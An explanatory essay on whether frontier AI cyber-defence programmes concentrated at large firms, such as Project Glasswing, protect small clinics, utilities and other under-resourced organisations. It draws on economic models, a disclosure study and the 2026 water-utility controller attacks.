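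Technology attacks use flaws in software, and are worse in a monoculture. The proposed remedy was to run the same program on every machine but scramble each copy's internal layout, so that an attack written for one copy fails on another. Microsoft was already doing this in Windows Vista, which Geer took as "total vindication". Schneider's report noted that the protection works only with some probability and typically turns a break-in into a crash. A clinic whose computers crash keeps its records private but can't see patients. If the same attack crashes 1,000 clinics in a day, they still all wait for the same repair service.

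Trust attacks start from one compromised machine and spread to others that trust it. Diversity helps the attacker in these cases. If a network has three kinds of computer, each with a 1% chance of a usable flaw, the chance of a way in is about 3%. This is a good reason for uniformity within the clinic's own network, but not between the clinic and the dentists, because their computers don't trust each other. A shared provider can connect them, though, because both trust its control system.

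The broadest recent defence of monoculture, Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), concerns hiring and lending. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 hiring model. Hedden and Raghavan warn against judging algorithms by a "quick analogy with agriculture". The most common objection to monoculture is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. They reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten go without a job however the firms rank them.

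That reply does not work for security, where the number of failures is not fixed. Security is closer to film awards, Hedden and Raghavan's own contrast case. Every jury can give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking probably would leave more actors without a prize. In the same way, one fault can stop every clinic. The number of failures is roughly fixed only when criminals work by hand, since a gang that can handle twenty victims at a time will attack about twenty whether or not the victims share a provider.

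Their point about free choice applies better here. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the total that self-interested choices produce. Hedden and Raghavan cited work showing that it is at most two, and usually much smaller, when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concluded that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it modelled. The 14% in the example of 1,000 organisations fits that conclusion, but only while customers can leave and know which defences they share.

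Hedden and Raghavan also doubted that separate decision-makers make independent mistakes, because people share biases and algorithms learn from overlapping data. Security has the same problem. If half of each organisation's 1% risk came from a flaw in software they all run, they would all fail together in 0.5% of years, even with separate defences. A shared provider whose own 0.5% risk already included that flaw would then be better than separate defences at any value of b. How far rival products and AI models share errors needs to be measured.

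They also argue that a monoculture can contain diversity. In their hiring simulations, an algorithm that averaged many independent assessments of each candidate did best, independent algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse. A security provider could combine several detection methods, so that one catches an attack that another misses. But if a single update or login system controls all of them, its failure stops them together.

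The objection Hedden and Raghavan found perhaps most compelling concerns learning. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each person picking whichever had paid better so far. When everyone saw all the earlier results, an unlucky start could steer the whole group away from the better option permanently. Separate groups that could not see each other's results identified the better option more often. Likewise, if every clinic uses the same detection product, they could all miss a better one unless the provider keeps testing alternatives.

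Finally, when everyone relies on a single algorithm, people have only one to game. Hedden and Raghavan thought a more sophisticated algorithm could reduce gaming in hiring, where most candidates are also trying to be good at the job. Attackers only want to get past the defence. They can buy the leading product, test their tools against it in private, and then attack all its customers with whatever works. The provider's failure rate may therefore rise with its market share. If extra attention from attackers raised it from 0.5% to 1%, each organisation would be as likely to fail as it was with its own separate defence, but all 1,000 would fail together.

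## The argument that the risk moves to those who are not served

Any of the 1,000 organisations in the example could sign up with the shared provider, but many real organisations can't. According to a third view of concentration, which focuses on those organisations, strong defences at the providers' customers leave the remaining losses with everyone else and may even steer extra attacks towards them.

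### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather ran security for a Swiss bank's regional offices and later for the Texas Education Agency, where she started with no staff and no budget. She coined the term "security poverty line" in 2011, according to SC Media's *Influencer*. In an interview written up by Joseph (2026) in *Risk Grustlers EP 20*, Nather described the line as the minimum resources an organisation needs to reach acceptable security. She told O'Donnell-Welch, in *Q&A*, that as well as money an organisation needs skilled people, the freedom to change its own systems and some influence over its suppliers.

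Price is the most obvious reason for falling below the line. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Claude Mythos 5.2 reads and $40 per million it writes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. At those prices, a scan that read a million-token program 500 times would cost $4,000 before the model wrote anything. Nather warned that tools that look affordable often need extra staff, integration work or consultants.

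Some defences are available only to customers with larger contracts. In August 2026 Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in its scanning product, Claude Security, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The company's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access, and customers on smaller plans can apply for only one.

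Even a free scanner helps little if an organisation lacks the staff to fix what it finds. Jisc's *Security Poverty* (2022), a summary of one of Nather's talks, noted that a dashboard built for experts may not suit a part-time administrator who needs to find and fix one problem. Experts also disagree about what that administrator needs. When a survey asked them for a minimum set of security tools, their lists ranged from four items to thirty-one.

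Old equipment is harder to fix with money. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because its software depends on something older than the iPhone. The clinic's ultrasound machine has the same problem.

Eligibility rules exclude others. Anthropic says applicants to the Cyber Verification Program must prove who they are, describe their security work and attest that they have certain security controls. Organisations below the line are the least likely to have those controls. Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, which could rule out customers whose contracts forbid it. The company is developing a version that leaves the data on the customer's systems.

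For a while, access also depended on nationality. In mid-June 2026 the Trump administration in effect barred everyone except US nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Poireault, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, 2026). About two weeks later it let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is now generally available, but a British software company that had built its patching around Fable 5 would have lost it overnight because of a foreign government's decision. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, objected that restricting access kept excluded defenders from scanning their code without stopping attackers from getting capable models.

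### When thieves move to another car

Being left out makes an organisation less safe than before only if protecting others increases the attacks on it. Economists call this displacement, and some of the clearest evidence on it comes from car theft.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car that police switch on and track when the owner reports a theft. Thieves can't see which cars have it, so they have to treat every car as a risk. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) gave the main results. The police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, against about 60% of all stolen cars, and made arrests three times as often. In central cities, every three Lojacks prevented about one theft a year. The buyers got less than 10% of the total benefit, because most of the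 prevented thefts would have hit other people's cars. In high-crime areas, the social benefit of an extra Lojack was up to 15 times its social cost, so too few people bought one.

Lojack had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford fitted it to certain models in four states and its dealers advertised which ones. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars. That prevented about 119 thefts a year, but thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year in states without Lojack. Roughly a fifth of the prevented thefts had therefore moved to those states. An earlier version of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), found that most of them moved, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

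Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, perhaps because the thieves were supplying a market for particular parts. Similarly, a criminal with a working attack on one firewall can use it only against organisations that have that firewall, so any displaced attacks would fall on those that have not installed the patch.

AI-era defence is partly hidden, like Lojack in Boston. An intruder usually can't see whether anyone is monitoring a network. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added to Project Glasswing in June. Its partners' products also run Mythos in the background. But hidden protection worked on car thieves because picking the wrong car could end in arrest, whereas an intruder who picks the wrong network often loses only a little time. Ellis pointed out that if 997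 of 1,000 automated attempts fail, the other three still make the attack worthwhile. Hidden defences protect outsiders mainly when a criminal loses more than a little time in a failed attack, for example when a monitoring firm spots a zero-day and the software's maker patches it for everyone.

Missing patches are more like the Ford models, because an attacker can find them by trying. Suppose a scan finds 100 organisations with the same unpatched flaw. A gang picks victims from them at random and extorts as many as it has the people to handle. A large provider then patches 60 of the 100.

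| Victims the gang can handle | Victims before the patch | Victims after | Risk to each unserved organisation before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

If the gang is small, the patch prevents no losses and only moves them to the 40 organisations without a provider, but if the gang can attack everyone, the patch prevents 60 losses and moves none.

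The best reply to the displacement argument is that many attackers are opportunists who attack any target they can. Ellis described AI tools that could attack tens of thousands of targets while their operator is at lunch. The more such tools relieve the shortage of skilled criminals, the less one organisation's defence increases the risk to others. But those others are then attacked whatever the large firms do.

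### How one firm's weakness undermines another's spending

An unserved organisation can also endanger a well-defended one that is connected to it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) develops this idea from airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and reached the plane through transfers at Frankfurt and London, so Pan Am's checks on its own passengers' bags could not have caught it.

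Suppose the clinic and the dentists exchange patient records. Without protection, each has a 20% chance of a break-in that costs it £1,000. Protection costs £185 and removes that risk. But an unprotected firm also has a 10% chance of passing an intruder to the other, and protection doesn't stop an intruder who arrives that way. The numbers come from Kunreuther and Heal, and multiplying every sum by 500 would not change which option costs each firm less. The table gives each firm's expected cost, with the clinic's first.

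| | Dentists protect themselves | Dentists do not |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic protects itself | £185, £185 | £285, £200 |
| Clinic does not | £200, £285 | £280, £280 |

If the dentists protect themselves, the clinic should too, because protection costs £185 and its own break-ins would cost it £200 on average. If the dentists don't, a protected clinic pays £185 and still faces an expected loss of £100 from them, a total of £285. An unprotected clinic expects to lose £280, made up of £200 from its own break-ins and £80 from those that come through the dentists. The £80 is 10% of £1,000, reduced by a fifth because a second break-in does no further damage. So the clinic saves £5 by staying unprotected, and the dentists reason in the same way. Both can get stuck with an expected loss of £280 when they could each pay £185.

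A subsidy of slightly more than £5 to the clinic is enough to get both to buy protection. The clinic will buy it whatever the dentists do, and the dentists will then buy theirs without a subsidy.

The problem gets worse as the network grows, because one infected computer can reach all the others. With the same numbers, a firm on its own would pay up to £200 for protection. With one unprotected neighbour it would pay up to £180, with nine about £77, and with 49 about £1.

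The model understates how well the clinic can protect itself. The clinic can limit what the dentists' computers can reach, and a "zero-trust" system, which checks every request even if it comes from a familiar machine, would cut the 10% chance. The clinic could also stop exchanging records with the dentists. Kunreuther and Heal suggested something similar for airlines, which could refuse bags from carriers that don't screen them. If the hospital across town stopped exchanging records with the two physiotherapists, it would be safer, but they might lose their referrals. The harm would still fall on the unserved, as lost business instead of a break-in.

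Concentration can help here. Kunreuther and Heal showed that a single insurer covering both firms would gain from requiring both to protect themselves, since it pays both firms' losses. A security provider that serves the clinic and the dentists could likewise sell them protection together. It has no such influence over the physiotherapists, who aren't its customers.

### Losses to people without a contract

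Even the clinic may buy too little protection, because it ignores what a break-in costs other people. Suppose a better monitoring service would cut the chance of a major attack from 2% to 1% a year. The attack would cost the clinic £500,000, so the service is worth £5,000 a year to it. If the attack would also cost patients and the hospital across town £1.5 million, the service is worth another £15,000 a year to them. A provider that has to charge £8,000 a year to cover its costs can't sell the service to the clinic, although it is worth £20,000 a year to everyone affected.

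Economists call the patients' loss an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision. The provider could in principle charge the patients, but there are thousands of them and few know the service exists. Passengers stranded when an airport's old computer fails are in the same position.

Prices therefore direct the best defence to organisations with a lot of their own money at risk, which are not always the ones whose failure would do the most harm. If a small laboratory that tests blood for ten hospitals closed for a week, it might lose £100,000 and delay operations at all ten. A bank with £10 million at stake would outbid it for the same scarce analysts.

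The developers of frontier models consider more than price when deciding whom to serve. Anthropic's test for most Glasswing partners is whether an attack could affect more than 100 million people, so it counts harm to outsiders, and OpenAI's subsidies favour water operators and community banks. But Anthropic applies its test to one organisation at a time, so a clinic with 10,000 patients falls far short of the threshold, even if it is one of a thousand such clinics that together serve ten million people.

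### Whether cheaper defence will reach them

The gap in access has narrowed quickly. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* complained that by late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the strongest cyber models. By late August, any Enterprise customer could scan its code with Mythos 5, less than five months after Anthropic announced the preview to its first partners.

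Cheaper tools may also be good enough. Aisle, a security company that combines its own models with open-source ones, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used software library, while Mythos Preview found one. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported the comparison and the view of Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, that most companies could start looking for flaws with existing, cheaper models. This is a small sample from one library, but it suggests that lacking the strongest model is less of a handicap than it first seemed.

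Lacking a better flaw-finding model was never the main handicap for most small organisations. Axios cited Verizon's 2026 data breach report, in which at least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. That doesn't show that criminals single out small companies, since nearly all companies are that small. Only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a vulnerability, so a better model would have done little about the rest. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC told Axios that companies should concentrate on fundamentals, such as controlling who can reach which data.

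Nather has often heard this advice, and Joseph quoted her answer: "If the basics were easy, they would already be done." In a small organisation, one person may run the computers, security and suppliers without a reliable list of what there is to protect. Nather wanted better-off organisations to help others move email and payroll to cloud services, where the provider handles much of the security. She also wanted them to press suppliers to include multi-factor authentication, a second check at login, in the basic product.

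Large providers are well placed to protect small customers by default. If Microsoft switches on a second login check for every small business that uses its email, a physiotherapy practice gets it without hiring anyone or passing an eligibility test. That would stop many intruders who have only a stolen password. It would not give the practice anyone to call at three in the morning if an intruder got in another way.

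## Whether better defence at the largest firms protects everyone else

Evidence can partly answer whether a two-person physiotherapy practice benefits when Microsoft or Google defends itself better. Project Glasswing made this possible to study, because Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few very large firms in spring 2026 and withheld it from most others for months. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the software of firms with and without access, using public records up to October 2026.

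### How the study compares firms

Anyone who publishes a software flaw normally attaches an identifier from a shared international list. Other databases record how severe each flaw is and when attackers first used it. Mosk collected the 176,384 flaws that entered the list between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 that appear only in China's national database, and matched each one to the firms whose products it affects.

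Thirteen firms count as having access, made up of the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The launch partners are Anthropic itself, the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the device and chip makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. About 12% of all the flaws affect the thirteen firms' products.

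The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could join Glasswing at any stage. A second group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, that were not members at launch. Some of these may have joined when Glasswing expanded on 2 June, so Mosk ends that comparison in May.

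A firm with access published about 29 flaws a month before the launch, while the average Chinese firm published less than one. Comparing totals would therefore mean little. Mosk asked instead whether the first group's count grew faster in percentage terms, using this equation:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws published that month in a firm's products. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect removes anything that changed for every firm at once. Access is 1 from the month a firm got the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth that came with the model. Adding 1 to N keeps months with no published flaws in the calculation. The data cover 280 firms from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch.

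β came out at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, the firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more flaws per firm per month.

That reading assumes both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no clear divergence before March 2026, by which time the partners were already using the model, and no effect in a test that set the launch date a year earlier. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms still gives roughly a doubling.

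Two other checks make the effect look smaller. Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms, though that comparison covers just two months after the launch and the increase grew later. The Chinese firms also had no access to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February onwards, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. Some of the gain may therefore have come from this public model, although part of the February change could be early use of Mythos Preview in March.

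### More flaws found, but no fewer attacks

The number of high-impact flaws, those that allow above-average damage, rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, increased about as much as flaws that make a program crash. The extra flaws were new reports rather than a backlog of old ones, since the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. The average firm's own security team accounted for about 4 published flaws a month before access and 32 after it.

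Fixing did not slow down, at least for the flaws that became public. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the fix arrived. Using those dates, Mosk ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the firms with access. The Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still shipped their fixes in a median of one day. But Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from all 13 firms. Unfixed flaws could be accumulating without appearing in public records.

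The results on attacks depend on the comparison group and on how long attackers are given:

| At the firms with access | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when published (zero-days) | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
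| Number of flaws exploited | Too few Chinese cases to tell | No clear change |

The last row matters most to the clinic. Before the launch, the firms with access published about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.9%) within three months. If the firms publish 680 a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to just under 1%, but the clinic faces as many exploited flaws as before. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall in the share as suggestive rather than established, partly because 13 firms is a small sample.

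Glasswing may still be preventing attacks that would have come later. Before it launched, attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so any benefit from finding flaws first would show up only after a delay. The 13 firms also have only about four zero-days a month, or 24 in six months, and chance can move a count that size by about five. A real drop of a quarter, to 18, would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

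More disclosures give attackers more published information to work from, and public attack code for the 13 firms' flaws rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers did not make more use of that code, which is some reassurance for organisations that are slow to patch. Mosk counted only five flaws from the launch period that attackers first used within 90 days after publication. That would fit attackers who have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws, like the gang in the earlier example that could handle twenty victims. AI tools that do the attackers' work could change this.

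However, these records are weakest on small victims. For the 13 firms' products, the median exploited flaw was already under attack on the day it was published. For Chinese products, mostly routers and cameras, evidence of an attack first appeared a median of 175 days after publication. Only 6% of the exploited Chinese flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws under attack, compared with 72% for the firms with access. If criminals switched from Microsoft's servers to the physiotherapists' router, the evidence might take half a year to appear.

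### Where the outside researchers went

Large software companies also depend on outside researchers, who search their products for flaws and report them, often for a payment called a bug bounty. None of these researchers got Mythos Preview, so those who specialised in, say, Microsoft's code suddenly had to compete with Microsoft's own staff, who were using a much stronger tool.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers whom vendors or databases had credited with at least one flaw in 2024. The study measured what share of each researcher's flaws were in the 13 firms' products, then tracked their monthly findings from January 2025 to September 2026. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than those with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. The chance of finding anything in a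 given month did not change, so researchers seem to have moved to other vendors' code rather than quit.

Better defence at the largest firms sent some of the people who look for flaws towards everyone else, so vendors without access gained scrutiny that they had not paid Anthropic for. Critics of concentration worry that such defence will send criminals towards those vendors instead.

Mosk identified 981 researchers who had done more than half of their 2024 work on the 13 firms' code. Before the launch, each reported about 0.02 flaws a month elsewhere, or about 20 a month for the whole group. Multiplying that by two and a half adds about 30 flaws a month, which is about 1% of the roughly 3,300 a month that firms outside the two main groups published before the launch.

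The 57% is also uncertain, because these researchers' findings in the 13 firms' code were already drifting down during 2025, and some decline is normal for people selected because they had a productive 2024. Although this experienced group moved away from the big firms, reports to those firms from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because people without any credited flaw in 2024 started searching their products.

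More reports help a vendor without access only if someone there can deal with them. Suppose the company that makes the clinic's booking software has ten employees and no security team. A researcher who finds a flaw in the software normally gives the company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix it. If the company doesn't answer, the researcher can get an identifier from an independent body and publish the flaw without the company's cooperation. The clinic would then be running software with a publicly known flaw and no patch.

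### From published patches to installed ones

The largest gap in the study is that Mosk observed when vendors published fixes, but not whether or when users installed them. Mosk therefore limited the conclusions to disclosure and repair by vendors, which leaves open how much safer the software in use has become.

The same fix can protect large organisations much more than small ones. Suppose a flaw would let attackers into 1,000 organisations, 100 of them large and 900 small. The vendor publishes a fix, which 90% of the large organisations and 50% of the small ones install before the attacks start. If attackers reach every organisation still exposed, they break into 10 large organisations and 450 small ones. The fix has prevented more than half of the break-ins, but 98% of the remaining victims are small. The vendor's record of published fixes would be the same whether half of the small organisations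 installed the fix or none did.

The comparison has other limits. Anthropic chose the 13 firms because their software matters to so many others, not at random. Chinese firms publish under stricter rules that require them to report flaws to the government within two days. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened those rules around the launch and found none, but could not see flaws that never reached a public database. The estimates also compare firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that had other AI tools, so they don't measure the value of AI as a whole.

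### Small firms and local governments

Two British ministries, DSIT and the Home Office, commissioned the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which interviewers questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. The fieldwork ended before Glasswing began, so the survey gives a baseline but can't show the programme's effect. The clinic, with its forty staff, would count as a small business and the physiotherapists as a micro business.

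| | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Victim of a cyber crime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |
| Board member responsible for cyber security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% |
| Reviews cyber risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

Small firms look safer in the first two rows, probably in part because a firm with eight employees has fewer people to trick than a firm with 800. But the survey counts only the attacks that firms noticed and were willing to report, and a business with nobody watching its network will miss more of them. The figures therefore don't show how much of the difference is real safety and how much is missed attacks.

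In the survey, 44% of micro businesses had an external cyber security provider, up from 39% a year earlier, but "provider" could mean anything from a round-the-clock monitoring service to a local IT contractor. Only 21% of micro businesses had a formal plan for responding to an incident, compared with 76% of large ones.

Among small businesses, the group that includes the clinic, the share that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a continuity plan that covers cyber security fell from 53% to 44%. Both returned to roughly their level of two years before. One small health and social care business told the interviewers that because of the economy "we can't just say okay well here's 18 grand" for new computers, and a Microsoft patch can't protect a computer too old to run it.

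Most of the breaches and attacks these firms noticed would not have depended on a software flaw. Among businesses that identified any breach or attack, 51% had experienced only phishing, and 3% of all businesses had been victims of a non-phishing cyber crime. Glasswing's extra fixes are therefore relevant to a small part of what small firms report. Flaws may still matter a good deal for the rare, expensive cases. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and among micro and small businesses the worst 5% of cases cost about £4,000 or more. DSIT and the Home Office warned that a survey of this size captures extreme costs poorly, and a loss like the clinic's £500,000 is an extreme cost.

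The survey leaves out public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so it covers the clinic but not the NHS hospital or the local council. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reported that a significant share of American local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes about five people. A town with three can't do that, and its security staff also have to apply patches, manage passwords and answer auditors.

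### The attacks on American water systems

Events in 2026 tested what frontier models could do for organisations like these. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, US agencies published a warning about attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and alarms. In the version updated on 22 July, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA and other agencies attributed the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the US government's main civilian cyber defence body.

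The group had been disrupting controllers in local government, water and energy since at least March. It rented servers, installed the manufacturers' programming software on them, and connected to controllers that their owners had left open to the internet. It then copied and altered the files that tell a controller what to do. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without its operators being warned. At one victim, the altered file kept the normal instructions working but overrode the ones that held the process within safe limits.

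A second wave began on 27 July. Three days later the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), reported incidents at utilities in at least seven states. The attackers reached two older series of Rockwell Automation controllers, changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords, which locked out the operators. Some utilities had flooding and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

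On the same day, CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and had forced some utilities to run equipment by hand for sustained periods. It said the attackers were targeting water organisations of all sizes. More than 30 of the victims were municipal systems in Minnesota, according to MeriTalk's *CISA urges water utilities to disconnect exposed systems*.

The FBI and EPA named no culprit for the second wave. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, described a memo to the water industry that mentioned Iran without direct evidence linking the country to the Minnesota hacks. The earlier campaign was attributed to an Iranian-affiliated group, but that does not establish who was behind this one.

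In late August, CISA said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems nationwide in July, most often through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem, as SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, and experts told CBS News, for *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, that they often lack defences. The July attacks therefore reached fewer than one system in a thousand, but nobody has published how many of the rest have a controller open to the internet.

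CISA, the FBI and the EPA did not mention a newly discovered software flaw in the July wave of attacks. Their main advice was to take controllers off the open internet and set strong passwords. Security Affairs' *CISA Warns Water Utilities* reports that CISA repeated this advice in August and urged operators to send remote connections through a secure gateway. Even if Mythos Preview had found every flaw in every Microsoft product, these attacks would have been no harder. They are weakest-link cases, in which extra effort by the strongest firm adds no protection.

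The recommended steps cost little, but a utility has to know that its controller is exposed before it can take them. CISA warned that equipment suppliers had sometimes installed modems that the utility never recorded and routine scans could miss. Even organisations with mature security needed to check for them. A small utility might have one operator who runs the pumps, reads the meters and has never seen a network diagram.

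The FBI and EPA noted that several of the small utilities attacked had similar network set-ups from outside suppliers, which may have let attackers repeat one success at many sites. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre for sharing threat information, therefore advised utilities to contact their suppliers instead of waiting to be contacted, in *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT*. If a regional contractor installs the same modem with the same settings in thirty towns, all thirty share any weakness in that set-up, and market-share figures for cloud or security platforms would not show it. The townspeople who had to boil their water had no contract with the contractor, the modem maker or any security company.

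### Offers of help and signs of use

In response to the attacks, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free model use, access to its Daybreak cyber models and technical help. OpenAI wrote that teams had used the support to review code and system configurations, confirm findings, write patches and check that they worked, while water service continued. Reviewing configurations is the right kind of help for an exposed controller. However, OpenAI did not say how many utilities took part, how much of the $1 million they used or whether any of them found a controller they had not known was exposed.

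The larger offer is the $1 billion programme that OpenAI announced in September. OpenAI wanted defenders to use the money within six months, by early March 2027. Divided evenly among America's water systems alone, $1 billion would come to about $6,600 each, but the programme is global and covers many other sectors. Without outside help, a town with no security staff could not do much with $6,600 of model use.

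OpenAI seems to recognise this, because the package includes training and technical support. Its pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center will give an initial group of public bodies and water systems access to the models and guided training. The stated aim is a method that could later spread to the center's thousands of members. SC Media described the pilot as a test of whether AI helps such organisations make better decisions and respond faster, so the pilot can't yet count as evidence that it does.

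OpenAI also held its second meeting for utilities in the week of the announcement, with participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia who collectively serve more than half the US population. Because the country has so many small water systems, one meeting could represent that many people only if most participants came from large utilities. Large utilities may well need the help, since CISA saw attacks on systems of all sizes, but they don't depend on a single operator as some small systems do.

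Ukraine is the first foreign partner to attract much notice. Here, too, the source describes an intention. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids*, a Ukrainian official said the government would use the tools to automate cyber security work in critical infrastructure.

Anthropic's support goes mainly to the people who write software. It committed up to $100 million in model credits to Project Glasswing and gave $4 million in cash. Zemlin reported that $2.5 million of the cash went to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many widely used free programs. Maintainers in the programme get the tools free.

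The balance between credits and cash may matter more than the total. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Credits pay for model use, which can include writing patches, but a volunteer maintainer still has to read, test and take responsibility for each patch, and only the $4 million in donations could pay for that time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, was sceptical at first but later told Zemlin that some AI-written patches were "pretty good", which suggests that reviewing them may get faster.

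Mosk's data give a modest and mixed sign of uptake. Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before the launch and 592 a month between June and September, and Google went from 70 to 671, but the Linux Foundation went only from 9 to 10. Some of the Foundation's work may appear under other names, and maintainers may not yet have caught up. Still, the gains visible in public records came mostly from the richest firms. That is not bad news for the clinic, which runs Microsoft's software and whose receptionist uses Google's browser.

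### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid most of the obstacles that keep small organisations from using the restricted ones. Users don't have to pass an eligibility test or buy an enterprise plan, a foreign government can't switch the models off overnight, and the data stay on the user's own machines. Open-weight models are weaker, but perhaps only by months. The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Mosk cites a similar judgement by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

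Epoch's estimate implies that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, would arrive around October or November 2026. Mosk also quotes a US government test that suggests a longer wait for the hardest work. On this test of building working attacks on known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the strongest public American models scored 38 to 41. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, scored only 21.4, so an average lag in months can hide a wide gap in the skill that matters to an attacker.

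A small organisation would gain less from open models than its security firm would. Running a large model takes expensive computers and someone who understands the results, and the physiotherapists, the clinic and the town waterworks lack both. Their suppliers could use open models to check products and settings for many customers at low cost. Attackers get the same models on the same day and can remove any safeguards. Mosk concluded that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome depends on the relative abilities of the two sides, and attackers speed up sooner than an organisation that installs patches slowly.

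### Data that would settle the question

The most useful missing number is the share of machines still running a vulnerable version some weeks after the fix comes out, broken down by the size of the organisation and whether it uses a managed provider. Companies whose products update themselves, such as browser makers, can count how many copies run each version. If small organisations' machines caught up with large ones' within a few days, the doubling of published fixes would be protecting small organisations too, but if half their machines were still exposed after a month, most of the benefit would be going to organisations that were already better defended.

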